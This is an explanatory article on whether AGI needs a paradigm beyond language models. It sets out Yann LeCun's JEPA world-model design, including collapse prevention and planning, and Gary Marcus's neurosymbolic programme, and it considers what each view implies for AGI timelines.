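# Does general intelligence need a new paradigm beyond language models? The positions of Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus and what they imply for timelines

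## What the claim says, and three ways to read it

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and several of the companies that build them expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with rival definitions that usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two of the best-known critics of that expectation, think LLMs will not lead to AGI. They think general intelligence needs a new paradigm, meaning a change in what a system learns or in how it computes its answers, not just more scale or ordinary refinement.

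LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technology underneath every language model (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He was chief AI scientist at Meta until November 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which has since raised $1.03 billion. He grants that LLMs write good code and will grow more useful, but says "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In July 2026 he was still calling them a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but that this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning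 Abstractions*). He proposes a system that learns to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract description of the world.

Marcus is a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who built an AI company and sold it to Uber. He has argued for more than two decades that neural networks need to be supplemented with explicit symbols and rules. In March 2022 he published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* claiming that deep learning was hitting a wall and proposing a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods.

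The opposing view, the scaling hypothesis, is that more computation, data and training applied to present methods will yield general intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote an early version in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his view, clever new techniques matter little compared with seven things: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps rewarding improvement at any size, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable as networks grow. Amodei gives a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

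LeCun accepts the value of scale but disputes the choice of what to scale. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors endorse the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

### How developers make a language model, and what they put around it

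A product such as ChatGPT is built in several steps, and much of the argument depends on which of them the term "LLM" covers.

Pretraining comes first. Engineers cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and pass them through a transformer, a network design from 2017 that compares the tokens of a passage with one another. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Formally, the model assigns a text of n tokens the probability

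P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and pretraining pushes down the average of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over trillions of tokens. The exponential of that average is the model's perplexity. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. To produce new text, software draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, which is what people mean by autoregressive generation. LeCun had worked for at least ten years on the same trick for video, and he told Manyika that its success with text surprised him. He puts the difference down to the vocabulary: a finite list of words allows a probability for each, whereas nobody knows how to spread probabilities over all possible next frames of a film.

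A newly pretrained network continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers retrain it on expert-written answers and then on human judgements. In the second step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates many outputs, people rate them, and the procedure adjusts the network to favour outputs like the ones they liked. LeCun objects to the cost of the expert answers, because there is no end to the questions people may ask. He argues that a system that looked brilliant can suddenly look stupid on questions outside the common ones that developers have covered.

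A computer can check the results of some tasks automatically, for example by running a program to see whether it works or checking a proof line by line, so reinforcement learning on these tasks doesn't need a person to rate each attempt. According to Amodei, developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training raises them by about the same amount.

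This kind of training works together with chain of thought, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. Each token of that text becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can use partial results it has already written down. Developers can also have a model generate many candidate solutions while a separate network scores them and keeps the best. LeCun calls this "a very primitive form" of search and says that systems that do it are "no longer pure LLMs".

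The last layer, the harness, is ordinary software rather than a neural network. A model by itself only turns text into text, and the harness supplies it with tools, memory, permissions and checks. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who passes slips of paper under the door. The harness is the program on the other side that reads each slip, carries out the errand and decides what information goes back in. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of that code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action, the program executes it and the cycle repeats.

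Such a layer can greatly change a result. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' own harness and 99.9% with one that improved its memory, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. A statement about what "a language model" can do is therefore incomplete without a description of the layer around it.

### Three readings of "LLMs are not the route"

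With the steps laid out, the slogan splits into three claims of very different strength:

- **(a)** Pretraining on text alone will not produce general intelligence.
- **(b)** Language models with reinforcement learning, search, tools and memory will not produce it either.
- **(c)** No system based on the transformer will, whatever it learns from and whatever surrounds it.

Claim (c) implies (b), and (b) implies (a), but neither implication holds in reverse. If a bare text predictor fails at arithmetic, that supports (a) but is weak evidence about a system that can call a calculator.

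Few of the people building these systems still dispute reading (a), which concerns text pretraining alone. Amodei's hypothesis was always broader than language models. His list allows for more than one training goal, such as next-token prediction or reinforcement learning, and he describes current practice as pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Marcus said in November 2026 that nobody merely enlarges language models any more, and accused the companies of letting the public believe otherwise. According to Infobae, he thinks they do so out of pride, having bet everything on neural networks, and because a simple story raises money more easily.

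One can accept (a), which says only that pretraining is not enough by itself, and still believe that pretraining improves models. Amodei says that it is still producing gains. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that better pretraining makes every later step easier, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes while it learns by trial and error, as R&D World reported. In late November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and proposed the figure as a gauge for pacing the whole field, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #196*.

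The dispute is over (b) and (c), and the dispute over (b) is complicated by the two sides describing the same systems in different words. Amodei sees reinforcement learning as the old hypothesis applied to a new training goal. He compares it with the move from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly to other kinds of writing, to GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the web and began to generalise. He expects the same to happen as the range of reinforcement-learning tasks widens, though he has a little doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

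Marcus considers the additions the new paradigm, or its beginning. In April 2026 he wrote "The paradigm has changed" in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, referring to Claude Code, whose half-million lines of conventional software he counts as symbolic AI. In a post on X the next month, Marcus (2026) called the product the biggest advance since GPT-4, but "still not AGI" and no victory at all for pure LLMs. So if a language model inside an elaborate harness did reach general intelligence, both Amodei and Marcus could claim the result, Amodei for scaling and Marcus for hybrids. Forecasters can ignore that dispute, because what matters for the date is whether companies' current approach leads to general intelligence, and (b) is the claim that it does not.

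LeCun does assert (b), and the additions don't address his reason. He thinks a capable machine should find its answers by searching an abstract continuous space for an output that meets a goal. Generating many strings of tokens and rating them is a form of search, but it takes place over tokens rather than in that space. Marcus's position on (b) is harder to determine. He denies that present hybrids amount to AGI but thinks they are a step in the right direction, and it is unclear how much more symbolic machinery a product would need before he would call it something other than a language model with tools.

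Neither LeCun's nor Marcus's position depends on reading (c). Goldfeder and colleagues find the case for world models persuasive, but they don't endorse any one architecture, and they reject the idea that a single paradigm should dominate. They object to predicting tokens, so their criticism would not apply to a transformer that predicted something else. Marcus says that attention over large amounts of data, the central operation of a transformer, is one of the things a mind does, so his view allows for a transformer as one part among several. This matters for timelines because a successor that can reuse the transformer, along with the chips and software built to run it, should arrive sooner than one that has to start from scratch.

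### What would count as getting there

All three readings contain the words "general intelligence", and the parties do not mean the same thing by them.

LeCun objects to the word "general". He argues that evolution fitted people to the tasks that kept them alive and that they are poor at others. For example, a $30 gadget beats most people at chess. He prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence" for the kind of intelligence seen in animals and humans. He does not insist on the human level, because he thinks current systems fall well short of animals in understanding the physical world and in planning. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in December 2025 that he had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that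 real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That seems right, but it settles little here, because one can drop the word "general" and still ask when machines will do what people do.

Their proposed replacement matters more. "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. It is measured by how quickly it learns something new. This shifts attention from what a machine can do today to how much training it needs for the next task. Language models look weak by that measure, since Amodei concedes that they train on trillions of tokens while a person hears far fewer words. But the definition can't yet serve as the endpoint for a forecast, because it sets no speed at which a system would qualify and leaves "useful" undefined.

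OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess this without testing a growing list of jobs. They also reject as inconsistent a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks, Marcus and others, which requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. LeCun and Marcus therefore do not agree on the target either.

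In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Their standard, as Johnson describes it for the university, is breadth across domains and depth within them. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability. It does not require a body either, and they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They grade the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is Olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They claimed only the first two tiers for the models of the day.

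Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal. Their objection is the title of their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, and Marcus published a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They use AGI in what they regard as its original sense: robust, flexible competence that holds up in novel situations. They say high test scores cannot establish such competence, because developers train on the tests or on close imitations of them, and performance then degrades in settings that differ only modestly. Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

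Their economic evidence is weaker. It includes studies of workplace automation from 2023, from which we can learn little about the systems of 2026. Their argument also contains a tension. One can test robustness under novelty from outside, by giving a system new cases and seeing whether it still performs well. But they add that behaviour alone gives no insight into the process behind it, and someone who relied on this could keep refusing the label however well the system did. For a forecast, the robustness test is therefore the useful part of the argument.

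A system might do most of the work people do at a computer, reliably and at lower cost, but be unable to cook in a strange kitchen, unblock a sink or watch a toddler. Brockman would call it AGI, because he uses the word for an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. He expects AGI in that sense within a couple of years. Chen and his colleagues would have no reason to object to the label. The system would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if computer work makes up most economically valuable work, which depends on how one counts. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus would want to see how it handled an office unlike any it had encountered before. It would fail Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, which is to walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, and it would lack the grasp of the physical world that LeCun is looking for.

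As an invented example, a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AGI in Brockman's sense will exist by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance that a machine will be able to run an unfamiliar home by then. If AGI is defined as requiring both abilities, she cannot give it more than a 20% chance, because two things together are never likelier than the less likely of them. If her even-odds date for the household machine is 2040, her even-odds date for this more demanding kind of AGI is 2040 or later. Changing the definition moves her forecast by a decade or so, even though her beliefs about the technology stay the same. Whether LeCun's claim is true under reading (b) also depends on the definition. Language models with tools and reinforcement learning might be enough for office work but not for running a home, in which case his claim would be false of Brockman's AGI but true of LeCun's own target.

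## Yann LeCun: world models that predict in an abstract space

In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one attempt, and any house cat can plan complex actions. He thought AI systems lacked memory, reasoning, planning at several levels of detail, and knowledge of how the world works that doesn't come only from text.

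### What he thinks language models lack

LeCun's main complaint is that language models lack a world model, by which he means a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his remark that everybody in AI is talking about agents, or systems that act in the world, but almost none of these systems can predict the outcome of their actions.

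A chatbot can describe what happens to a glass that someone pushes off a table, but LeCun objects to how such a system chooses its actions. A language model generates the tokens that request an action, and no separate part of it predicts the outcome of each alternative. It can write out a comparison of outcomes in its chain of thought, but only to the extent that training has made such text likely.

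He also wants machines to find their actions by optimisation, searching an abstract space instead of strings of words. He traces the idea of search to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote a program called the General Problem Solver in the 1950s. A machine that works by search needs one part that checks whether a proposed solution is good and another that looks for the best one. Newell and Simon did not realise how quickly the work of searching can grow. The work of finding the shortest route through a group of cities, for example, grows exponentially with the number of cities. LeCun accepts that no single method of search suits every problem.

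The design LeCun set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) includes a memory with an entry for each object or place. If someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, the system can update the entries for the bottle and the two rooms and leave the others unchanged. The notes that a harness saves for a language model do a similar job in plain text, but LeCun's memory would hold numbers, which training could adjust along with the rest of the system.

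LeCun wants machines to learn from continuous, noisy data such as video, sound and scientific measurements, and this requirement shapes the whole design. His other arguments against language models include the claims that errors accumulate as a model generates tokens and that text holds too little information about the world. Someone could reject both claims and still accept his case for predicting in an abstract space.

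### Why he would predict words but not pixels

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 probabilities, one for each possible next token. A video frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10^9,864 possible forms, and no computer could store a probability for each.

This alone proves little, because a page of text can also take an astronomical number of forms, and language models deal with that by handling one token at a time. Engineers have tried the same with video. They cut the images into small squares, turn each square into a list of numbers, as language models do with words, and train a huge model to predict the next few frames. LeCun told Manyika that this doesn't work very well.

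His deeper reason is that the earlier frames lack much of the information needed to predict the next one. Nobody can predict the movement of leaves in the wind, the ripples on a pond or the texture of a carpet that has yet to come into view. Suppose a car is approaching a fork in the road, and engineers train a model to output the single picture with the smallest average squared error. Its best output is the average of the possible futures, which shows a faint car on each road. A model that generates one sharp future avoids this problem, but it also has to choose a position for every leaf, even though the leaves don't affect where the car goes.

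LeCun compares this with physics. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, amount and temperature, and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. He thinks both science and intelligence are based on finding such descriptions, which keep what helps a prediction and drop what nobody can predict.

Video generators have since weakened part of his argument. In September 2026, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, announced a model that generates up to a minute of high-resolution video. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model keeps scenes consistent in three dimensions and improves with more training computation. It uses diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time, so it can produce a plausible frame without listing a probability for every possible frame. The number of possible frames therefore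 doesn't prevent video generation. LeCun can still argue that generating all that detail is a wasteful way to plan a movement, and that a plausible video may not be an accurate prediction.

Some designs fall in between. In November 2026, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released an open-source world model that predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video from it. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the reconstruction lets researchers check a prediction against what really happened. LeCun's design lacks this step, which causes most of its technical difficulties.

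### The 2022 design, module by module

LeCun describes the 2022 paper as a position paper and says others had already formulated almost all of its ideas. Psychologists have discussed mental models of the world since the 1940s, and control engineers have used equations to predict the effects of actions since the 1950s. LeCun adds a plan for combining these ideas in a machine that learns its model of the world mostly by watching. The machine would have six modules, and the example of a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf helps explain what each one does.

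The perception module turns camera images into an estimate of the state of the world, a list of numbers called s. For this task, s should include the positions of the cup, the shelf and the arm, but not the colour of the wall.

The world model, which LeCun considers the most complex part, fills in what the sensors miss, such as the far side of the cup. It also predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of movements. It must allow for more than one outcome, since the cup might slip.

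The cost module reduces a state to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and which the machine acts to keep low. It is a weighted sum of two groups of terms:

C(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + uₖ·ICₖ(s) + v₁·TC₁(s) + … + vₗ·TCₗ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which engineers write by hand and learning never changes. They might penalise too much force on the joints, a low battery or, in an example from Meta AI, wasted energy. The TC terms come from a critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. To train the critic, the machine retrieves an old state from its memory, along with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from that state. The arm can then avoid a grip that usually ends in a dropped cup, without having to simulate the whole fall each time.

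A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs. The actor proposes sequences of actions and improves them. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand, for example by setting the weights u and v. LeCun hypothesizes that animals have a single world model that they reconfigure for each task, so that what they learn about gravity while doing one thing carries over to the next. But a machine with a single world model can plan only one thing at a time.

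LeCun suggests using transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, for longer-range predictions about objects and their interactions. The configurator would steer these transformers with extra tokens.

LeCun wants the intrinsic costs fixed so that the machine cannot drift towards bad behaviour. He also argues that an objective is easier to write than a full set of behaviours and works better in unexpected situations. But the intrinsic costs are functions of s, and the machine learns how to compute s, so what they measure depends on that learning even if their formulas are fixed. A rule such as "keep people from pain" needs a number in s that reliably represents a person in pain, and an engineer can't write the rule by hand until training has produced that number.

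The machine can act in two ways, which LeCun calls Mode 1 and Mode 2. In Mode 1, a policy network computes an action directly from the state, a[0] = A(s[0]), without using the world model. In Mode 2, the machine plans with the world model, which takes far more computation. It can then train the policy network to imitate the plans, so that a skill that first required planning becomes automatic.

A language model acting as an agent resembles Mode 1 in many ways, and LeCun grants that a Mode 1 policy can be quite sophisticated. But he objects that learning such a policy without a world model is slow and potentially dangerous. Nobody can compute how a small change in an action would change the real world's response, so the policy has to learn by trying many slightly different actions. This objection is strong for cars and robots but much weaker for programs and mathematical proofs, where a computer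 can run a million failed attempts without hurting anyone.

### How a JEPA learns

The joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is LeCun's method for training the perception module and the world model together. "Embedding" is another word for the list of numbers that an encoder network computes from its input. For a robot, the training procedure would go as follows:

1. Take a video clip x, a clip y from a moment later, and a record of the action a that the robot performed in between.
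2. Pass both clips through encoders, which gives the representations s(x) = Enc(x) and s(y) = Enc(y).
3. Give s(x) and the action to a predictor, which outputs a guess at the second representation, ŝ(y) = Pred(s(x), a).
4. Measure the distance between the guess and the real thing, for example ‖s(y) − ŝ(y)‖².
5. Adjust the encoders and the predictor to make that distance smaller, and repeat with other clips.

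None of these steps reconstructs the clip y. If the encoder gives the same s(y) whether the leaves blow left or right, the predictor doesn't have to predict their direction. The drawback is that a JEPA can't produce video of the future it predicts.

Some uncertainty matters too much to drop, such as which road the car takes at the fork. For this LeCun adds a latent variable z, an input that stands for whatever x and the action leave open. Here z could be a single bit, 0 for left and 1 for right, and by trying both values the predictor produces both futures. During training, the procedure picks the value of z that gives the smallest error:

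F(x, y) = min over z of D(s(y), Pred(s(x), a, z))

The variable z has to carry as little information as possible. If z had as many numbers as s(y), the predictor could copy z to its output without using the video. Every possible y would then have a value of z that gives zero error, and the system would have learned nothing about which futures are likely.

Training a JEPA therefore strikes a balance between keeping information and making prediction easy. LeCun admits that the design of the networks sets this balance implicitly, and nothing guarantees that the details lost are the unimportant ones. A ball that rolls out from between two parked cars is about as hard to predict as the leaves, but a driver needs to know about it. The latent variable could carry information about the ball, though training also pushes to limit how much that variable carries. As a partial remedy, LeCun suggests training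 extra outputs on quantities that engineers already know are useful for the task. That would probably help with a self-driving car, but it would help less with a machine meant for situations its engineers haven't thought of.

### Collapse, and how to prevent it

The five steps have a trivial solution. Suppose the encoder outputs the same list of numbers c for every clip and the predictor also outputs c. The error is then always ‖c − c‖² = 0, but the representation contains no information about the clips. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the representation varies along only a few of its many dimensions. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse this way because its targets come from the video, whereas a JEPA computes its own targets, so training can make them easy to predict.

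Contrastive methods, one family of remedies, also train on mismatched pairs, such as a clip and the continuation of a different clip, and push their representations apart. LeCun used to work on them but argues against them in the 2022 paper because, in the worst case, the number of mismatched pairs they need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

He preferred VICReg, a method he had published with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce. It adds two penalties to the prediction error, both computed over a batch of examples. The first grows when any number in the representation varies too little across the batch, which stops the encoder from giving every example the same representation. The second grows when two of the numbers rise and fall together, which stops the encoder from storing the same fact repeatedly.

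Other groups train a student encoder to match the output of a teacher encoder. The teacher's parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's, and the training error doesn't adjust them directly. This works if engineers tune it carefully, but there is little theory to explain why it works or predict when it will fail.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the search for remedies to "a game of Whac-A-Mole" and try to replace it with a single principle. They first ask what shape the cloud of representations should have when its later tasks are unknown. If the cloud is long in some directions and flat in others, simple predictors fitted on top of it will be less accurate for some tasks, and their estimates will depend more on which training examples they happened to get. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the best shape for a given total spread is an isotropic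 Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions that is equally wide in every direction.

They then add a penalty, called SIGReg, for departing from that shape. Comparing two clouds directly in hundreds of dimensions takes too much computation, so the method looks at shadows. At each training step, the software draws random directions and projects the batch of representations onto each, which leaves one number per example. It then measures how far the distribution of those numbers is from a standard bell curve:

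T = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

Here N is the number of examples, and φ̂(t) is the average of e^(itu) over the projected numbers u, a curve that uniquely identifies their distribution. The term e^(−t²/2) is the same curve for a standard bell curve, and w(t) gives less weight to large values of t. The penalty is the average of T over the directions. By a known theorem, two clouds that match along every direction are identical. A constant encoder produces a single spike along every direction, so its penalty is large.

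The full training goal has one setting, λ, which balances the two parts:

loss = (1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05. They also build an X-shaped cloud of points to show what VICReg can miss. The points' coordinates have the right variance and are uncorrelated, so the cloud passes both of VICReg's checks although it is far from round. SIGReg detects it because the cloud's projections onto some directions don't follow a bell curve. The software draws new directions at every step, so 16 at a time can do better than thousands that stay the same.

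The new penalty kept training stable on about 50 network designs without a teacher. In those experiments, x and y were different crops of the same image, with no action in between. The results are good evidence that one simple penalty can prevent collapse, but they do not test whether a robot could plan with the learned representation. The proof about the ideal shape also assumes that nobody knows the later tasks. Someone building a machine to put away cups knows quite a lot about its tasks, and might do better with a representation that gives more room to cups.

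### Planning with a world model

Once the encoder and predictor work, the machine can plan. Starting from the current state s[0], the actor proposes actions a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model predicts where they lead, one step at a time:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module scores each predicted state, and the plan is the sequence of actions with the lowest total score, C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]). Because all the modules are differentiable, software can calculate how much a slight change to any action would change the total. It uses these calculations to improve the plan, with the same calculus that developers use to train neural networks.

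Suppose a gripper slides along a rail towards a cup 10 cm away. The state is the gripper's position, each action moves it by some distance, and the cost of a state is the squared distance to the cup. The actor proposes two moves of 2 cm. The world model predicts positions of 2 and 4 cm, so the total cost is 8² + 6² = 100. Lengthening the first move would reduce the cost at a rate of 28 per centimetre, because it brings both positions closer to the cup, and lengthening the second would reduce it at a rate of 12. The actor lengthens each move by a tenth of its rate, to 4.8 and 3.2 cm, and the total cost falls to about 31. If the motor can't move more than 6 cm at a time, repeating this adjustment leads to moves of 6 cm and then 4 cm, with a total cost of 16.

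The robot carries out only the first move. It then looks again and makes a new plan, in case the gripper slipped or someone moved the cup. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the machine learns both the world model and part of the cost function.

A real arm would plan over a list of hundreds of learned numbers, and the cost may not change smoothly. A glass in the way either falls over or doesn't, and trying a tiny change in the plan may not reveal which will happen. For such cases LeCun allows other methods, including the tree search used in chess programs, which generates many candidate sequences and evaluates them. He calls a similar method primitive when a language model uses it. The remaining difference is that his machine would evaluate predicted states of the world, while a language model's scoring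 network evaluates text. That could help a lot with moving a glass but not much with proving a theorem, where the text already contains everything relevant.

### Planning at several levels

Planning one small movement at a time fails for long tasks, because the predictor's errors build up with each step and the possible futures multiply. If each step can turn out in two ways, 20 steps give more than a million futures.

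LeCun's answer is to stack one JEPA on another. The lower one makes detailed short-term predictions. The upper one takes the lower one's representations as input, drops more detail and predicts further ahead. He points out that a driver can predict roughly when she will arrive at work even though she can't predict every car and traffic light on the way.

Planning works from the top level down. The upper level looks for a few abstract actions that would reach the goal. These can't be executed directly, so each one serves as a condition for the level below to meet. In the example of the cup, the upper level might plan that the arm holds the cup after two seconds and that the cup is over the shelf after four. The lower level takes each condition as an objective and searches for joint movements that satisfy it. With more levels, the machine could break down a trip to work into a drive to the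 station and a train ride, and then break down the drive into smaller and smaller steps, ending with individual muscle movements.

In most existing methods of hierarchical planning, engineers choose the intermediate steps in advance. LeCun wants the machine to learn them, and he concedes that the problem is difficult and has few solutions. The 2022 paper shows how the levels would connect but reports no working system. It says the main open question about data is how much a machine can learn by watching and how much it must learn by acting. If machines must learn a lot by acting, progress will depend on robots or good simulators and will be slower than if they could learn mostly from existing video.

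### AMI Labs

LeCun developed these ideas at Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, whose billion-dollar funding round was recent news when he spoke at Brown on 1 April 2026. He has a financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end, though he argued for world models years before he had a company.

AMI has said little about what it is building. At the All In conference in September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, who had worked with LeCun on earlier JEPA models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports his remarks and adds that AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors with partner organisations.

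The secrecy conflicts a little with LeCun's own views. He told Manyika that unpublished work isn't research, because the people doing it can fool themselves, though he makes an exception for engineering close to a product. Outsiders have to judge his approach by the published JEPA papers, but they can already download and test the Abu Dhabi model, which reconstructs video in a way that LeCun's design avoids.

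### What he has said about dates

LeCun gives dates less often than his confidence about language models might suggest, and he attaches no probabilities to them. His main statements, in order, are these:

- In June 2022 he wrote that designing and training world models was arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI "over the next decades".
- In March 2024 his slides said that "we are nowhere near human-level AI today".
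- In January 2026 he told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that the industry would eventually hit a dead end, after years of work and hundreds of billions of dollars. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) reproduces the passage.
- In the conversation with Manyika, published in early 2026, he dismissed the idea that a team of ten people working in secret could reach AGI within a few years. He expected AI to remain a tool for scientists "for a long time".
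- On 1 April 2026 he said at Brown that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human intelligence, but would not have reached it. He added that it was almost certainly much harder than people think, because over 70 years of AI it always had been.

The last of these is the most useful to a forecaster because it rules out human-level intelligence by April 2031, five years after that lecture, even in LeCun's best case. A forecaster who fully trusted him would give close to zero probability to any earlier date. But the statement doesn't include a date by which he thinks human-level intelligence is as likely as not, or an estimate of how long the work would take once people were convinced.

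Discussing the history of deep learning, LeCun told Manyika that an idea can take five to thirty years to get from publication to changing an industry. Counted from 2031, a similar delay would put the arrival roughly between 2036 and 2061. LeCun has not made that forecast, and the delay between a convincing path and a finished machine might be shorter now that investors will put a billion dollars into a company without a product.

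In the Brown statement, LeCun is also talking about intelligence as he understands it, which includes the physical competence of a cat or a ten-year-old. He gave no separate date for a machine that does only the work people do at a computer.

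## Gary Marcus: neural networks combined with symbolic systems

LeCun wants to replace the language model with a different kind of neural network. Marcus would keep the language model as one component and connect it to a symbolic system, meaning software that works with explicit symbols, rules and records, as databases and formal logic do. Researchers call the combination neurosymbolic AI.

### From children's verbs to a four-step programme

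For his doctorate, Marcus worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn the English past tense, and compared the children with the neural networks of the time. Children sometimes say "goed" or "breaked", though he found that they get the verb right about 96% of the time. Networks made similar mistakes, which some researchers took as a sign that they learned as children do. Marcus disagreed, because the networks depended on how closely a new verb resembled familiar ones, whereas people can add "-ed" to anything. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Brian Greene, the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he gave the example that people understand at once what it means to say that Yeltsin "out-Gorbacheved" Gorbachev, although no verb they know sounds like that.

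In 1998 he found a similar limit in networks that had learned to copy binary numbers. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued more generally that people do a kind of mental algebra, with rules that apply to any input, and that a network needs symbols too if it is to match people.

By 2018, much larger networks dominated the field. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published that year, Marcus listed their faults, including their need for large amounts of data, but wrote that he saw no need to abandon them. He compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, a good tool for a job that also needs hammers and wrenches.

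*The Next Decade in AI* (2020) is Marcus's fullest plan. The first of its four steps is the hybrid of networks and symbols. The others are a large store of knowledge, the ability to reason with it, and models of a situation that the machine builds from what it reads or sees. In April 2026 Marcus wrote that the first step had happened and that the other three would follow in time.

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a survey by Marcus and the Edinburgh computer scientist Vaishak Belle (Belle and Marcus, 2026), describes combining neural networks with symbolic systems as probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. Marcus therefore expects AGI to need some such combination, but he does not claim that attaching a logic program to ChatGPT would produce it. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) argued that because language models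 make things up and cannot check their own work, we should either give them up or use them inside larger systems, much as a child uses times tables alongside long multiplication. The tables stop at 12 × 12, but long multiplication lets the child work out 13 × 14.

### What the symbolic part contributes

The basic device of symbolic systems is the variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything. For example, a program might contain the rule "if x is a parent of y, and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". It will give the right answer for people whose names it has never encountered, because the rule doesn't depend on the names. A neural network trained on examples of families may also get this right, but nobody can be certain that it will for every name.

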